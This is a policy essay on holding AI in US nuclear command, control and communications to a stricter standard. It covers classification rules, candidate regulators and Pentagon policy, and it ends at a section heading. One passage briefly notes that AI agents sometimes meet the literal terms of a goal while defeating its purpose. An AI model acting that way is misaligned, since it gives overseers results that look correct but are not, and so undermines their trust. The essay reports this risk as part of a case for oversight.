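# Stricter standards for AI in classified nuclear weapon systems, and how to check them despite secrecy

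## Background: AI in nuclear weapon systems and the rules of secrecy

A country's nuclear weapon system includes the warheads, the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and the much larger network of sensors, computers, radio links and people through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. Armed forces have used computers in that network since the Cold War and are now adding newer artificial intelligence (AI), especially software that learns its behaviour from data. A mistake there could, at the extreme, help start a nuclear war, which is the argument for holding this AI to a stricter standard than the AI in other military equipment. Checking it against such a standard is difficult because nearly all of it is secret. A civil aviation authority can demand a manufacturer's test results and publish what it finds, but hardly anyone can do the same for missile-warning software. A regulator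 has to start by learning what the parts of the system are, what AI each part uses, and which secrecy rules cover it. Most of the public evidence is American, because US commanders testify publicly to Congress and US think tanks write about what they hear.

The systems used to command and control nuclear weapons are known collectively as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They must ensure that a legitimate order always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one, and these two requirements conflict. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), which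 grew out of a workshop with 30 officials and specialists, gives a figure above 250. Outsiders cannot determine which is right. Most of these systems also serve conventional forces, so it is hard to say which AI counts as "nuclear". For example, software that sorts radar tracks for a regional missile-defence crew may also supply data for nuclear warning.

In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. AI can damage one without affecting the other. A jammed radio link is a fault in NC3, but if a commander believes something false because of a confidently worded summary on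 a screen, the fault is in command, and all the equipment may be working to specification.

### The parts of the system and the AI in them

The first stage is early warning, in which satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars pick up the missile later, once it climbs into view. Computers raise an alert when the signals cross preset thresholds for heat or for a ballistic path. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert in the United States requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, and that the wider principle of confirming an attack with two different types of sensor is called "dual phenomenology". The alert then goes to a command centre, where people check it against other sources before anyone decides on further action.

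Nuclear weapon systems already use AI, though mostly of an older kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a second primer from the same institute, describes rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. It also describes Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that were previously in separate systems.

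*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. According to news from September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, planned a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Both projects show what the military wants to buy, but neither proves that a learned model is part of the live nuclear warning chain today.

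Decision-support software helps commanders act on a warning. According to Saltini and colleagues, existing software characterises threats from raw sensor feeds, tracks the readiness of forces, lays out options with their consequences, and composes an authenticated launch message once a person has decided. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of nuclear operations, said it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, while Cotton's 2025 statement to Congress included a section on AI in NC3 and a pledge to keep a human in the loop. This means that a system cannot complete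 an action unless a person decides that it should. There is no public information on which tools STRATCOM has, which models they use or how they were tested.

Planners prepare strike options in peacetime and revise them in a crisis. Cotton said he would rather tell a president to wait a couple of minutes for options than a couple of hours. Saltini and colleagues go further and expect AI to re-rank targets continuously as intelligence arrives, with targeting officers approving the changes. They say they infer this from speeches, policy documents and unclassified research. Elsewhere in the primer, they judge that the next version of a naval data link will probably include AI, although its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention AI in describing it. They may well be right, but a regulator could not enter that judgment in a register of systems. The firmest public fact about planning software is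 an upgrade that merges older mission-planning systems into one real-time tool. General Stephen Davis, who leads Air Force Global Strike Command, described it to the Senate in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026) without mentioning AI.

The experts at the Federation of American Scientists workshop put planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses, partly because a planning model would need a great deal of information on an adversary's forces and likely behaviour, and much of what exists is theory. They put early warning among the lower-stakes uses. That makes some sense for the rule-based data fusion they had in mind, and they saw more risk once the discussion turned to generative AI. Their classification is a poor guide to the risk of a learned model that helps identify missiles.

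The United States maintains several routes for sending orders to its nuclear forces. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites reach submerged submarines, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay orders if an attack destroys the ground stations. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director at Global Strike Command, said at a 2025 symposium that AI should pick the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of the many links an enemy had compromised. He also said that a human must stay in the loop, because corrupted data would leave no way of knowing whether the output was sound. TWZ reports both remarks from the same panel. They are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear what a human in the loop would check if operators cannot judge the routes.

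Davis told the Senate in April 2026 that his command was turning to machine learning to detect and defend against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. He did not name any products or give error rates or dates.

Delivery systems are the missiles, bombers and submarines. Davis reviews the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers and mentions no AI aboard any of them. (The Navy's submarines fall outside his command.) AI turns up in maintenance instead. The Minuteman III missile has stood on alert for 55 years, and Davis counts 410 risks from ageing parts that could affect its availability. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, from August 2026, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintenance data now spread across 60 disconnected systems. The workshop experts saw little risk and some benefit in maintenance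 uses. That seems right for most parts, but less clearly so for a component that prevents accidental detonation. A wrong prediction about such a component is a matter of nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control of the weapons, so that they never go off by accident or without authority.

Warheads are handled separately, by the three weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. After the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, the laboratories came to rely on simulation, smaller experiments and inspection to judge whether ageing warheads still work. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that researchers at the three laboratories would use its reasoning models, with OpenAI staff who hold clearances reviewing the uses. Saltini and colleagues write that Anthropic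 began a classified collaboration with the NNSA in April 2024 to evaluate how its Claude models perform in the nuclear domain and what risks they pose. The specifics are classified, so the public knows which companies' products are involved but almost nothing about how they are used. Outsiders could not tell whether a model was helping a physicist debug code or helping certify a warhead.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

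The term "AI" covers several kinds of system, and a checker would have to check different things in each. A classifier takes one fixed type of input and picks from a fixed list of answers, usually with a score. It is an example of narrow AI, the kind that Mishra and Reiner write is now entering NC3. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text and can respond to almost any request in fluent prose, but what it writes can be false. An agent is typically a language model with tools and a goal. It searches databases, runs programs or sends messages over many steps, often without a person approving each step.

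A classifier's answer on a given case is right or wrong, so a checker can count its errors. A language model's summary of a crisis is harder to check, because every sentence can be accurate while the summary misleads by what it omits. For an agent, the checker also needs a record of its actions, because agents sometimes meet the literal terms of a goal but defeat its purpose, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as a known weakness.

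Public reporting in 2025 did not reveal whether any NC3 system used generative AI, which includes language models. In September 2026, Shanahan nonetheless warned that frontier models worsen automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, and add a danger he calls "epistemic capture". His main point was that AI may do its greatest harm by shaping what commanders believe, even if it has no authority over a weapon. His warning also covered conventional intelligence and command systems, because they inform the same commanders. A regulator that looked only for AI near the launch controls would miss most of what he describes.

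### Why reading the code does not work

In older warning software, engineers write the rules. A rule might raise an alert if a heat source stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and follows a ballistic path. A reviewer can find that rule in the code, ask where its thresholds came from, and trace what happens when a reading falls just short of them. Such programs still have bugs, but each bug is in a particular place in the code.

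A learned model works the other way round. Engineers collect examples with the correct label attached, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match the labels. A very small network of this kind fits on one line:

p = σ(W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Here x is the list of measurements, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights, and σ is a function that converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A reviewer can understand that line in a few minutes, but a network that distinguishes cats from dogs could use the same one. The weights are what make it a missile detector, and a realistic model may have millions of them, with no notes explaining what they do.

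If nearly all the real launches in the training data came from a few known test sites, the model may have learned to recognise the sites as much as the flame. It would score very well on test data from the same sites but might fail on a launch from a submarine, and nothing in the code would look wrong. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such models get their behaviour from data, so they can act in ways their designers never anticipated, and even experts often cannot fully explain a given output.

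Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and they connect this preference with deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. But a trained network with frozen weights can be deterministic and still have reasoning that a reviewer cannot follow. The reviewer then has to test the model on many cases and probe how it responds, and both require access to the model and its data.

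### A hypothetical launch classifier

In a hypothetical example, a warning centre installs a learned classifier to sort satellite detections. The classifier takes a short series of infrared measurements that show how bright a heat source is at several wavelengths, how the brightness changes, where the source is and how it seems to move. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which the software displays to the duty crew as "missile launch" above a set threshold and "not a launch" below it. The classifier is not connected to any weapon and does not assess whether a launch is hostile. As Agahi points out, that judgement depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

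Suppose sunlight glints off high cloud and the classifier labels it a launch with a score of 0.97. The crew has watched the classifier get it right for months, so they pass the warning up. Radar should supply a second opinion, but a distant missile rises over a radar's horizon only some minutes after launch. By then, senior officers may already be on a call, where they hear "high confidence" without seeing the faint heat signal behind it. A president would have at most tens of minutes to choose a response, perhaps far fewer. The risk grows if other software uses the classifier's score to decide which faint radar returns deserve attention. The two sensors are then no longer independent, and one fault can mislead both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The classifier can also miss a real launch. A wrong "not a launch" label may remove a missile from the screen, and the crew cannot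 overrule a label on something they never saw. Warning systems without any learned model also produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

### How classification works

Anyone who wants to examine that classifier meets the secrecy rules in layers, and different officials guard different layers.

The first is the classification level. An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 sets three levels, according to the harm that officials could expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order protects information such as military plans, weapon capabilities, intelligence methods and the weak points of important systems. An authorised official makes the original decision to classify information, and anyone who later copies it into a new document must carry over the marking. The order also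 forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, a clause that a regulator may want to cite.

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. The government grants it after investigating someone's background for signs of unreliability, foreign pressure and similar risks. A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to any particular information. Under a rule called need to know, the holder must also require the specific information for assigned work, and whoever controls the information decides whether they do. The rule limits how much one spy or careless employee can give away, but it also means that an office under inspection can refuse to show information to an inspector with a Top Secret clearance.

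Some information has further restrictions on access. Intelligence agencies put material that could expose their sources and methods into compartments, each of which requires its own approval. Special access programmes are stricter still and admit only people on a list. A few senior officials, including the secretary of defense, may create one when they judge that ordinary protection is not enough for an exceptional threat or vulnerability. Congress receives reports on the Pentagon's programmes, but for the most sensitive ones the secretary can waive the normal reporting and inform only a few senior members of the defence committees. The Joint Staff also has a separate category for the most sensitive details of nuclear command and control, such as those in the president's war plans.

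Restricted Data comes instead from a statute, now the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress passed to keep others from learning how to build a bomb. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. People call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, without an official having to mark it, unless the government has released it. The courts have never really settled how far this rule reaches into the work of private citizens with no government access. The Department of Energy runs the category and grants its own clearances, the higher of which is called Q. People who work for the Pentagon need a further briefing before they see the more sensitive design information. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, covers matters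 like stockpile sizes and storage sites and is still classified despite its name.

For the launch classifier, the crew's procedures might be Secret. The faintest flame the satellite can detect would probably be protected in an intelligence compartment, since an enemy who knew that limit could design around it, and the training data would reveal it. If the sensor came from a special access programme, the checker would also need to be on that programme's access list. Restricted Data rules would hardly apply, because a heat sensor contains nothing about the inside of a warhead. If the model instead predicted how a plutonium component ages, those rules would cover the checker's notes from the first line, and a different department would be in charge and require a different clearance.

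## Choosing who regulates

In the United States, nobody outside the Pentagon has a legal duty to check the hypothetical launch classifier before a warning crew relies on it. The one Pentagon office that might check it has lost most of its civilian staff since 2025. A government that wants a stricter standard for nuclear AI therefore has to decide who will apply it. The law excludes the obvious candidates, civilian AI regulators, almost everywhere.

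### Where civilian AI law stops

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety duties for AI across the EU economy, but Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A product that also has civilian uses is still covered for those uses. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to factories and to a missile-warning centre, the software must meet the Act's rules for the factories, but the Act does not restrict how the warning centre uses it. Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces remain exempt because both uses are military.

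Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024, excludes national defence from the convention's scope. Another clause lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

The United States has no general AI statute. Civilian agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. The memorandum excludes AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines that term to include systems for the command and control of military forces, so the exclusion would clearly cover the launch classifier.

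Separate presidential instructions govern national security AI, and a president can rewrite them without Congress's approval. One from June 2026 ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to revise their buying rules within 120 days so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy law.

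Congress has filled part of the gap by requiring the Pentagon to assess its own AI systems. Section 1533 of the Act for fiscal year 2026 creates an internal team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to write an assessment framework by June 2027. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its "major" AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential roles, may have very few users. The threshold could exclude a classifier used in one warning centre while covering a chatbot that helps staff fill in travel forms.

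US states cannot regulate AI in nuclear weapon systems, because the Constitution bars them from controlling federal operations unless Congress consents. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law on compensation for sick workers at Hanford, a former plutonium plant, because the law treated federal contractors worse than other employers. A state that wanted to inspect missile-warning software would lack both the authority and the security clearances. Scotland, which hosts Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, is in much the same position because the law reserves defence to the Parliament in London.

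### Seven bodies that might do it

The regulator therefore has to be a national body with access to classified information. Seven bodies in three countries are plausible candidates. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the system. For US missile warning, that is mainly the Space Force and Strategic Command, and for US warheads it is the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

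| Body | Legal power | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Independence from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (US) | Approves test plans and reports results; no veto over use | Broad within the Pentagon | Weapon testing | Outside the armed services but under the defense secretary |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US) | Recommendations that the energy secretary must answer | Broad in law, disputed in practice | Nuclear engineering | Separate agency |
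| Inspectors general (US) | Audits, investigations and recommendations | Broad, but the defense secretary can block some audits | Mostly auditing | Inside the department; the president can remove them |
| Government Accountability Office (US) | Audits and recommendations | Broad, with limits on intelligence | Auditing, with some scientists and engineers | Works for Congress |
| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (UK) | Authorises defence nuclear activities | Broad | Naval reactors and weapon safety | Inside the Ministry of Defence |
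| Office for Nuclear Regulation (UK) | Licenses sites and can prosecute | Cleared inspectors at licensed defence sites | Nuclear engineering, some AI work | Outside the ministry |
| Defence nuclear safety authority (France) | Reviews safety and advises ministers | Broad | Reactors and weapon systems | Reports to ministers |

None of the seven has AI in nuclear warning as its assigned subject.

### The Pentagon's test office

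The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest fit for the classifier. It determines whether weapons and important equipment work when ordinary troops use them under realistic conditions. For the classifier, that would mean watching real crews use it on realistic data. Congress created the office in 1983 after testing scandals over the M16 rifle and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes, the director monitors and reviews all operational tests in the Defense Department and can speak directly to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. The president can remove the director but must give Congress the reasons. The secretary can field a system despite a damning test report.

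Recent cuts have weakened the office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reduce its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. By September it had recovered to 45 positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though this overstates the loss of oversight because some of those programmes had finished testing, merged or closed. The office also eliminated its directorate for space and missile-defence systems, whose work was the closest to missile warning, and another for emerging technologies. New units for space and cyber have since grown faster than most of the office.

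*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the fullest account. It was published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The testing office's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and they had less space secure enough for classified work. A tester without a secure room cannot open the classifier's files. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes. The law does not currently list them, so a secret warning programme below the size of a major acquisition could legally escape review. Military Times notes that the audit established a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops.

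By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed every unclassified annual report from its website, according to a letter of protest from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies of the reports online (POGO, 2026). The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

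Congress keeps passing laws to protect the office, with little effect so far. Section 904 of the 2026 Act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain teams that attack the department's own systems to support operational tests, unless he first certifies the decision to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request still proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed having the same office check that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports both proposals.

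Section 212 of the compromise text of the 2027 Act, dated 8 December 2026, returns to the subject. Its heading in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mentions deputy directors and the availability of annual reports, but not staff numbers or classified programmes. The June committee version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dealt only with the deputies. It required enough of them to supervise the office, all from the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service. Rank matters because a junior official will find it harder to tell a general that his warning system failed its test. The old deputies stood roughly level with a two-star general, but Hegseth's reorganisation replaced them with more junior staff.

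### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Energy Department ran the nuclear weapons plants for decades with little outside supervision. By the 1980s reporters were describing contaminated soil and water and violations of worker safety, and in 1988 Congress created the Safety Board in response. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated profile, attributes 40 years of environmental and health damage to that lack of oversight. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), the department itself describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants. The Board advises the secretary in both roles but does not take over either one.

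The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the only independent federal overseer of about 100 defence nuclear facilities at 10 active sites, according to the Government Accountability Office. By law it may review the safety standards for these facilities, examine designs before construction, investigate accidents and unsafe practices, and post inspectors at the sites. It can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

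The Board sends a draft recommendation to the energy secretary, who has 30 days to comment. It then adopts a final text and publishes it, apart from anything classified. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part. If the secretary accepts it, the department writes a plan to carry it out. If the secretary rejects it, the Board can reaffirm or revise it, and the secretary must then make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress. When the Board sees an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who decides.

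According to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*, the Board has no regulatory authority, and the department need not follow its advice. The Board's influence comes from making a refusal public. That seems to have worked for a long time, since AllGov reports that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation when its profile was published. It would work less well for missile warning, where both the recommendation and the refusal would probably be secret.

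The Atomic Energy Act excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, although the Board may see weapon information that it needs for its work on the facilities. It could ask about a model that schedules plutonium work at Los Alamos, because a bad schedule could endanger workers. It would have no authority over a model that helps to certify a warhead, or over the launch classifier, which belongs to a different department.

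The Board also has to fight for access. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the Board to facilities above a set hazard level, let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and narrowed the Board's role in protecting workers on site. The Board replied that the Atomic Energy Act let the Board decide what information it needed. It held public hearings on the order, and at the end of 2019 Congress sided with the Board and strengthened its legal right of access. The department revised the order in 2020, and the two sides signed an agreement in 2022.

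The dispute has returned, and in a letter to Congress in the summer of 2026 the Board's chair complained that officials had denied it unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reporting from Nevada). Losing the schedules is probably the worst of these, because inspectors can't watch dangerous work if they don't know when it will happen. Inspectors of AI systems would have the same problem if nobody told them when a model was due for an update. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a campaigner's account, adds that the denials extended to Los Alamos while it was increasing production of plutonium cores for warheads.

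By law, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The Board notes that at most three may belong to one party. It needs three members for a quorum. It fell to two in January 2025, when its former chair retired, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that another member's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. Since 2020, the law has stopped most members from staying on after their terms expire, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Lee was still the only member in August 2026.

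The Board's staff are still working, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) notes that the Board reported to the department in October 2025 on safety at the Los Alamos plutonium building. But after a year without a quorum, the Board can offer little more than nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its formal recommendations were also nonbinding, but the secretary had to answer them publicly, whereas he can ignore a staff letter.

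### Inspectors general and congressional auditors

Each large US department has its own inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and mismanagement. The Pentagon's inspector general could audit the classifier programme immediately, because the office already has cleared staff and a legal right to the department's records. But nuclear warning involves sensitive operational plans and intelligence matters, and the defense secretary can stop an audit that touches either if he judges it necessary to protect national security. Congress then receives notice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those of the Pentagon and the Energy Department. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

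GAO has more protection, because its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot fire him or her. It has also examined this subject before, in an audit of missile-warning computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But it cannot make anyone act on its findings. In December 2025 it gave the Pentagon 13 recommendations on weapons testing, and by August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of them, according to Senator Warren's office. Congress could not solve this by giving GAO the power to block a system, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove, such as GAO's head, may not carry out the laws.

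Auditors also tend to review a system after it is in use. They can explain why a classifier failed, but a regulator has to decide beforehand whether a crew may use it.

### How Britain and France divide the work

Britain has two regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses sites such as Aldermaston, where the government's warhead company works. It has the stronger legal authority because its powers come from Parliament. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence and sees the weapon more closely, since it covers much of what civil licensing leaves out, including the safety of the warhead design and of submarine reactors. Both regulators work at some dockyards.

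In 2024 the civil regulator also published principles for AI in nuclear applications with its American and Canadian counterparts, though the three regulators had power stations in mind. The ministry's regulator is harder to judge because in the late 2010s the ministry, citing national security, stopped publishing the regulator's annual reports, which had warned of a shortage of nuclear engineers.

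In France, a delegate for defence nuclear safety heads a small authority that answers to the ministers for defence and industry. The delegate's remit covers secret nuclear installations and "military nuclear systems", which include weapon systems and nuclear-powered ships. This remit is wider than the US Safety Board's. The delegate reviews the safety files, but ministers sign the main authorisations.

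Both countries have shown that a regulator can oversee nuclear weapons without making their designs public. But their regulators deal mainly with radiation, explosions and reactor accidents. A false warning of attack involves none of these until someone acts on it, so it probably falls outside their remits as well.

### Should the operator regulate itself?

The people who run missile warning have a serious case for checking their own systems. They know the sensors and their history of faults, which an outsider would need years to learn. They can correct a problem on the day they find it. They can also argue that every extra person with access might leak secrets or have their computer hacked by a spy.

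The best evidence for self-regulation is Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Energy Department office in charge of the reactors on US submarines and aircraft carriers. The Safety Board has no jurisdiction over it, and it reports no reactor accident since the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. This record is partly due to its director, who serves for eight years, far longer than most military postings, and controls the technology from design to disposal. It also helps that reactors run every day, so bad practice tends to produce visible trouble. A launch classifier, however, will almost never see a real attack, so its operators could be wrong for decades about how often it misses one without discovering the error in their daily work.

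The weapons plants, by contrast, had capable engineers and operated under strict secrecy but still accumulated 40 years of contamination. In a smaller failure in 2014, investigators implicated more than 90 Air Force missile launch officers at a Montana base in cheating on proficiency tests. Commanders had treated near-perfect scores as a condition of promotion, so officers shared the answers. An AI team whose funding depended on its own test results would be under similar pressure.

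Critics usually underrate the argument for speed. If the old software raises more false alarms than the new classifier, each month of review leaves the crew with the worse system. A regulator with a fixed deadline for its answer would address most of the legitimate worry about delay. The Pentagon already favors speed over scrutiny. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech, according to Military Times. His AI strategy memo of January 2026 adds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. An official under those instructions is badly placed to hold back a nuclear warning system, even if the same priority may be reasonable for logistics software.

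The argument about leaks is weaker. The people behind the best-known American leaks of recent decades, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, all worked for the armed forces or intelligence contractors, not for an oversight body. Twenty inspectors would add little to the number of people who already have access. The main danger is that a regulator that examined every system would have files on the weak points of all of them in one place. It could reduce that danger through the way it inspects, by leaving the papers with the operator.

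On balance, the case for a separate decision-maker is strong, at least for AI that can affect a judgement about an attack. The operator should still do most of the testing, because it has most of the knowledge, but the separate decision-maker should decide whether the results are good enough.

### Ways to set up the regulator

The United States could act most quickly by rebuilding the test office. Congress could require it to review every learned model in NC3, however small or secret the programme, and could pay for the secure rooms and specialists. The office already works inside the Pentagon's secrecy rules, so it could start within months. But the defense secretary oversees both the office and the systems it tests, and in 2025 the secretary removed most of its staff with a single memo. The office also has no authority over the Energy Department's warhead work.

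Congress could instead extend the Safety Board's authority by deleting the exclusion for atomic weapons and adding AI to its functions. This would suit a model that predicts how plutonium parts age, because the Board's staff already know the plants and the department's secrecy rules. It would be much less suitable for missile warning. The Board would also need new members before it could issue any recommendations.

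A new commission with power over both departments would be the most thorough solution. It could require a license for each use of AI and refuse the bad ones. But it would take years to build, since few people understand both machine learning and nuclear operations, and even fewer of them already have the clearances. Its members also might not be very independent. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the legal protections against presidents dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will, according to *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about the federal government. A president could also argue that, as commander in chief, he cannot let a commission deny him a warning system in a crisis, so any law that passed would probably have to let him override a refusal.

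The most practical arrangement is probably to divide the work between a technical authority inside the government and GAO. The authority, modelled on Naval Reactors, would cover both departments and would have to approve each system before use. Its head would serve a long term and would not report to Strategic Command or the programme offices. GAO would audit the authority every year and report to the armed services committees, in secret where necessary. The president could still dismiss the head, but the auditors, who work for Congress, would remain. A serious weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on members of Congress reading classified reports and caring about them.

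Whichever body Congress chose, the law would have to specify what happens when the regulator cannot act. Refusal is the safer default for a new AI system. If approval were automatic, a government could get every system approved by leaving the regulator's seats empty, and the Safety Board's history shows how easily seats become empty. But an urgent repair to a warning system might then have to wait for a Senate confirmation, so the law would need a short emergency exception for restoring a system that the regulator has already approved.

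## Deciding which uses to ban, restrict or leave alone

Before setting technical requirements, the regulator has to sort the uses of AI in the nuclear forces into those it will never allow, those that need its approval, and those that can follow ordinary military rules. Requiring approval for every use would overwhelm it with routine software, such as programs that manage spare parts, while enforcing only a short list of bans might leave AI that classifies missile launches unreviewed. US law does very little of this sorting. Several bills in 2026 were meant to do more, but their nuclear clauses mostly cover AI that launches weapons, which hardly any American official wants to build.

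### What binds the Pentagon now

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has never been clearly defined. The vagueness is partly deliberate. US officials have argued that the right amount of judgment varies, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to react faster than any sailor could. That is a fair point about guns, but it gives a nuclear regulator nothing to measure. A regulator couldn't tell from the directive, for example, whether 90 seconds is enough time for a watch officer to accept or reject a classifier's label.

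The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it would not cover the classifier, which only sorts satellite detections. The classifier would therefore not need the senior review that the Pentagon requires for new autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise on nuclear AI. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond launch to warning and intelligence, so it covers more than the nuclear bans in the 2026 bills. But a posture review sets policy only for the administration that wrote it.

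Congress wrote a narrower version into law in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including how the weapons work, how messages from commanders are validated, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions.

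Section 1638 is a statement of policy, which is legally much weaker than a prohibition. A prohibition names who may not do what, so an inspector can compare a system with the rule and find a breach. Section 1638 gives no official a duty to test whether the classifier compromises a safeguard, and it sets no penalty if it does. A regulator could not refuse a system because of it, although a senator could quote it at a hearing. Congress can set a firmer limit by writing "the Department may not" into law or by forbidding any spending on a use in an appropriations law. An official who knowingly breaks such a spending ban commits a crime under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutions are practically unknown.

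### The bans in the 2026 bills

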